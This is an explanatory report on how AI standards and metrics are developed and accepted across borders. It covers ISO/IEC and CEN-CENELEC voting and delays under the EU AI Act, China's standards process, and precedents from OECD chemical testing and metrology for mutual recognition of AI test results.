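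To pass ISO's enquiry vote, a draft needs two-thirds of the P-members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. Suppose 30 P-members and 10 other countries vote. If 21 P-members vote yes, the draft meets the first requirement with 70%. But if the remaining nine P-members and two of the other countries vote no, 11 of the 40 votes are negative, or 27.5%, and the draft fails. A fairly small group of governments can therefore block a standard, though one government alone can't.

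Every member's vote has the same weight, but members that send experts to the working group have more influence over the draft. A country that can't afford to send experts first sees the text after others have chosen the metric, when the metric is much harder to change.

### Which AI standards contain a metric

In July 2026, SC 42 had 44 published standards and 48 in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet. The European AI committee, JTC 21, had 18 published and 35 in development. Many of these standards deal with how an organisation manages its work. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, covers matters such as policies, responsibilities and internal reviews. An auditor certifying a company against it examines the company's procedures but doesn't score its AI systems.

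The table separates process standards from those with measures or test methods. Descriptions of the drafts come mainly from the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. "EN" marks a European standard and "prEN" a draft of one.

| Standard | Main content | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | process: AI management | published in 2023 |
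| EN 18286 | process: quality management for the AI Act | published in July 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | process: risk management | public enquiry in 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 5259 series | data quality, including ways to measure it | mostly published |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks | partly published; the part on statistical methods was in its final vote until April 2026 |
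| ISO/IEC 4213 | performance measures for tasks such as classification and recommendation | in development in July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | metrics and other ways to evaluate language systems | in development in July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | testing of AI | in development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | measures of bias | draft in July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | metrics for datasets, such as how representative they are | draft in July 2026 |

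The process standards are further along than most of the metrics because the same management rules can apply to a hiring tool and a medical device, whereas each needs its own accuracy test.

A standard can specify how to calculate an error rate without specifying the test items or a pass mark. The European draft standard on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), an entry in the register of DIN, the German standards body.

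For language models, the most relevant project may be ISO/IEC 26200, which is meant to define testing methods and performance criteria. ETUC reported in February 2026 that members had approved it as a new project. If it takes the full 36 months, it will come out around the start of 2029.

### Why Europe's standards were late

CEN and CENELEC often adopt ISO/IEC standards, and were considering ISO/IEC 42001 too. But they don't intend it to support the AI Act, which addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. They wrote EN 18286 to support the Act instead. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives a company no presumption that it complies with the Act.

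The European Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was published, so the drafters had to start work on technical details while the law was still changing. The standards were due by April 2025, but when the deadline came, the drafters expected to finish in 2026, as Kroet (2025) reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*. A second request in 2025 moved the deadline to August 2026, when the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply.

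The committee explained the delay to EU governments in a presentation, *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025). It said the standards were complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts were new to writing standards. Commission staff were also in the working groups, checking whether the drafts met the Commission's request.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures to speed up the development of standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts who would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft then passed its public enquiry, the two bodies could skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS.

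The draft on quality management was the first to go through the enquiry, and it failed. ETUC reports that too few countries supported it, that those countries represented too small a share of the population, and that it drew 1,288 comments. The committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London to deal with the comments. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

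That legal effect is narrow. EN 18286 covers only the provider's quality management, so it creates no presumption that the provider's product is accurate.

The accuracy standard is much further behind. In February 2026 it shared a draft with robustness, as the second part of a "trustworthiness framework". By July the framework's listed parts were logging, transparency and human oversight, and accuracy was not among them. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists accuracy as a separate fourth part, begun on 4 August. The drafters can presumably reuse their earlier text, but the measurement standard that the Act most obviously needs was still at an early stage three years after the first request.

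The European Union postponed the high-risk rules to 2027 and 2028 partly because the standards were late. It also blamed delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment, the checks that show whether a product meets the rules. The Commission had wanted the new dates to depend on when the standards were ready, but legislators chose fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Fixed dates give companies more certainty, but the rules could apply before the accuracy standard is ready.

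Certain EU product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment if they apply the relevant standards. For products with high-risk AI, the amended AI Act allows this only if the manufacturer also follows standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's technical requirements for such systems. A single missing standard could therefore force a manufacturer to pay for an outside assessment.

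### The Act's clause on benchmarks

Article 15(2) of the AI Act directs the Commission to work with bodies such as "metrology and benchmarking authorities" to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy, robustness and other aspects of performance. Metrology is the science of measurement, and its authorities include the national laboratories that maintain units such as the kilogram.

The clause has no deadline and doesn't require anyone to use the results. The European Union changed several neighbouring articles in 2026 but not this one. The clause has produced few visible results so far. The EU has helped pay for sites where companies can try out AI for hospitals, farms, factories and cities, but has not published an official set of benchmarks under the clause. An international task group of metrologists is working on safe and trustworthy AI, according to *Examples of international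 activities* (2026), a page from OIML, the organisation for measurement in law and trade. The group's first product is an overview of AI regulation.

The Commission could make the clause more useful by starting with a few products. For example, it could pay hospitals and metrology institutes to build a shared test for software that reads mammograms, with new images every year. A general benchmark for accuracy would be much harder to build and less useful.

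### How China writes its standards

China's Standardization Law, which took effect in its current form in 2018, provides for national, industry, local, association and company standards. National standards can be mandatory or recommended. The standard for labelling AI-generated content is mandatory, but the one with the 90% rule for generative AI is recommended. The recommended standard can still matter to a company that needs to show regulators its service is safe.

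A 2021 plan from China's Communist Party and State Council aimed to cut the average time to develop a national standard to under 18 months by 2025. In 2024, the industry ministry and three other agencies called for more than 50 new national and industry AI standards by 2026, and for Chinese participation in more than 20 international ones.

Companies and researchers also help write the standards. According to SESEC, a researcher from the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the working group on trustworthy AI, and his or her deputies came from three companies, including the facial-recognition firm SenseTime. China had an association standard for assessing deep-learning algorithms by 2018, five years before the Commission's first request to CEN and CENELEC.

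China is a voting member of SC 42, which held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018 and has an American secretariat. Critics in the United States and Europe worry that the Chinese state coordinates its companies and rewards them for proposing international standards, whether or not the standards are needed. They also fear that standards could spread surveillance technology. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were shaping facial-recognition standards at the ITU, whose standards many developing countries adopt as policy.

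China's defenders can reply that Western companies have dominated standards committees for decades and that the rules call for participation. According to OIML's summary, China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative favours open cooperation and opposes monopolies. Other powers also protect their influence. CAISI wants practices that reflect American values, and since 2022 EU law has allowed only European national bodies to make key decisions on standards that the Commission requests.

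Both sides have a point, but checking whether a proposed metric favours products from the country that proposed it would be a better way to judge influence than counting proposals or committee seats. A Chinese proposal for a sound robustness test would help everyone, and China still has only one vote in the enquiry. One way to check for favouritism is to run the metric on models from several countries before the vote.

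Keeping rivals out can also hinder a country's own companies in standards work. After the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, American companies were unsure whether they could discuss technology with it in standards meetings. The Commerce Department changed its rules in 2020 to let them take part.

### What a country needs before it accepts a foreign test

Suppose a laboratory in Singapore tests a hiring tool and the developer wants to use the result in Canada. Canadian officials would need four things:

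- **A common method.** The test must measure something that Canadian rules care about, in a way they recognise. A crosswalk between the two countries' frameworks can help to find gaps, but doesn't replace a shared method.
- **A competent laboratory.** The usual evidence is accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025. An independent body checks the laboratory's staff, methods, records and estimates of uncertainty, for a stated list of tests. Accreditation for testing toys says nothing about testing chatbots.
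- **Comparison tests.** The laboratory should measure the same items as others and get results that agree within a known margin.
- **Legal recognition.** Canadian law or an agreement must allow officials to rely on the result.

Accreditation bodies in many countries already recognise one another's work under a worldwide arrangement signed in 2000. The arrangement doesn't bind regulators, so a government can still reject a report from a laboratory that one of these bodies has accredited.

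The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to accept foreign conformity assessments "whenever possible", if they are satisfied that these give equivalent assurance, which leaves a reluctant government plenty of room to refuse. The EU's AI Act offers a firmer route, since Article 39 allows foreign bodies to assess high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the EU.

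### The precedent from chemicals

The OECD has run a system of this kind since 1981, when its members adopted a decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical according to OECD guidelines and good laboratory practice, the other members must accept the data when they assess the chemical's safety. They can't demand a repeat just because the test took place abroad.

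The system grew out of a scandal in the 1970s, when American officials found that Industrial Bio-Test, a large contract laboratory, had faked safety studies on drugs and pesticides. Regulators realised that a good test method was not enough unless someone checked that the laboratory had followed it. The rules for good laboratory practice therefore cover how a study is run. They require a named director to take responsibility, staff to write the plan before they start, a separate unit to check their work, and the laboratory to keep the raw data so that inspectors can reconstruct the study.

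For example, a company that wants to sell a new pesticide in Japan and Brazil might have it tested in India.

1. The laboratory chooses the OECD guideline for each property. One guideline tests for skin irritation on small pieces of human skin grown in a laboratory. If half or fewer of the cells survive, the substance counts as an irritant.
2. Before using that test routinely, the laboratory shows that it can correctly classify ten substances whose effects are already known.
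3. India's monitoring authority inspects the laboratory regularly and audits some of its studies.
4. Experts from other countries periodically evaluate the Indian authority.
5. The company submits the same report in Japan and Brazil. Officials there who doubt it can ask the Indian authority to audit the study.
6. Japan and Brazil each decide whether to allow the pesticide.

The last step is probably the main reason governments could agree. They accept the data but keep their own thresholds for approval, so one country can ban a pesticide that another allows. The OECD estimated in 2019 that its chemical safety work, to which this system is central, saves governments and industry over €309 million a year.

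Countries outside the OECD can also join, and Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand are full participants. A country preparing to join must accept participants' data, but they don't have to accept its data until its monitoring system passes an evaluation. This protects quality, but a similar system for AI could put Kenya in the same unequal position.

The chemicals system also shows how to retire a test. In 2002 the OECD deleted its guideline for the classic oral poisoning test, which used large numbers of animals, after adopting alternatives that used fewer. Members therefore no longer had to accept new studies that used the old method. An AI agreement would need to retire saturated or leaked benchmarks in the same way, but much faster.

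### The precedent from metrology

National metrology institutes have had a similar arrangement since 1999. They recognise one another's calibrations, for example of the weights that laboratories use to check their scales. To take part, an institute lists what it can measure and with what uncertainty. Other institutes review the list, which appears in a public database.

The institutes also measure the same object in turn and publish how far each result is from a reference value. Suppose an institute's result for a weight is 20 micrograms above the reference value. If the uncertainty of that difference is 30 micrograms, the result agrees with the reference. If the uncertainty is only 10 micrograms, the result disagrees, and the institute has to explain the discrepancy.

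The institutes themselves signed the arrangement, and it doesn't force any regulator to accept a certificate. NIST and China's National Institute of Metrology both take part, so American and Chinese government scientists can recognise each other's measurements despite their countries' political rivalry. However, measuring mass is much less sensitive than measuring how a chatbot answers questions about politics.

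### Where AI differs

A laboratory can check its skin irritation test on a substance known to irritate skin, but no AI model has a known level of fairness or honesty that could serve the same purpose. Laboratories could all test a fixed copy of an open model, as the three institutes did with Llama-3.1 405B, and compare their scores. This would reveal faults in their software but would not show whether the test is valid.

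Testers could partly fill the gap by building models with known faults. For example, they could program a chatbot to reveal a password in 5% of conversations and see which laboratories find the leak. Any laboratory that missed it would clearly have a problem, though even those that found it might miss subtler faults that nobody planted.

AI products also change quickly. A two-year study of a chemical remains useful because the chemical's structure stays the same, but a developer may change a chatbot's model, instructions and filters several times in two years. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but not for changes that the developer planned and documented in the first assessment. An international agreement would need a similar rule, so that a result remains valid after a small correction but doesn't carry over to a new model.

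The OECD can publish its guidelines for testing chemicals because doing so doesn't change how toxic a pesticide is. But an AI system can learn test items that are made public, so an AI agreement would have to keep many of the items private and let inspectors from other countries examine them.

The most awkward difference between testing chemicals and testing AI is access. Chemical companies also supply the samples and pay for most of the tests, so a developer's involvement doesn't in itself disqualify the results. But inspectors can check a sample's identity, while a tester who reaches a model over the internet depends on the developer to provide the version that customers use. At a 2025 workshop, the ITU recorded "limited and unequal access to AI models" as a gap in testing worldwide. Several leading companies have since promised outsiders more access, but Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access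 is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure that the results are useful.

A workable agreement would probably have to require developers to identify the exact version tested, keep a copy, and allow occasional checks that customers are getting the same version. It would be easiest to start with open models and with products such as medical software, where regulators already control changes. Getting countries to accept each other's test results for the most capable closed models will be harder.

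### Speed and legitimacy

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, has called the typical standards cycle "not fit for purpose" for AI, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel*. The table compares four documents that took different routes.

| Document | Time taken | Who could shape it | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network's July 2026 guidance | about six months from the American draft it builds on | mainly its ten members | none |
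| China's first safety requirements for generative AI | under five months from public draft to final text in February 2024 | China's cybersecurity standards committee, after public comments | not a formal standard, but useful evidence for regulators |
| A typical ISO/IEC standard | up to 36 months from approval | national bodies worldwide | none until a law or contract refers to it |
| EN 18286 | 41 months from the first request to legal effect | national bodies, with public comments and Commission oversight | presumption of compliance with part of the AI Act |

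If members had started a standard when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, they could still be working on it at the end of 2027. By then, any benchmark written into it would probably be saturated or part of newer models' training data.

The slow route gives outsiders some power. National bodies forced further work on EN 18286 by rejecting the draft, while a country outside the Network had no vote on the July guidance. But a long procedure isn't necessarily fair. After a complaint about how Europe's AI standards are made, the European Ombudsman examined how the Commission oversees transparency and the range of experts involved. In 2026 it welcomed the Commission's cooperation but found that important issues remained.

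Governments can combine the two routes. China turned its quick document into a national standard in April 2025, 14 months after issuing it. ISO and IEC members can similarly propose an existing document directly for the enquiry vote. The Network could use its guidance in a few more joint tests, correct any problems, and ask a national body to submit the revised version. Countries outside the Network would then get a vote, though on a text that others had written.

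It would also help to put only the lasting parts into the standard, such as how to sample items, check the judge, calculate uncertainty and report the result. A smaller group could replace the test items every few months under the standard's rules. That group would have power over results, because harder items lower everyone's scores and can push a product below a country's pass mark. Its members should therefore come from several countries, and they should run the old and new items on the same models before switching, so that regulators can see how much of a change in scores comes from the new items.
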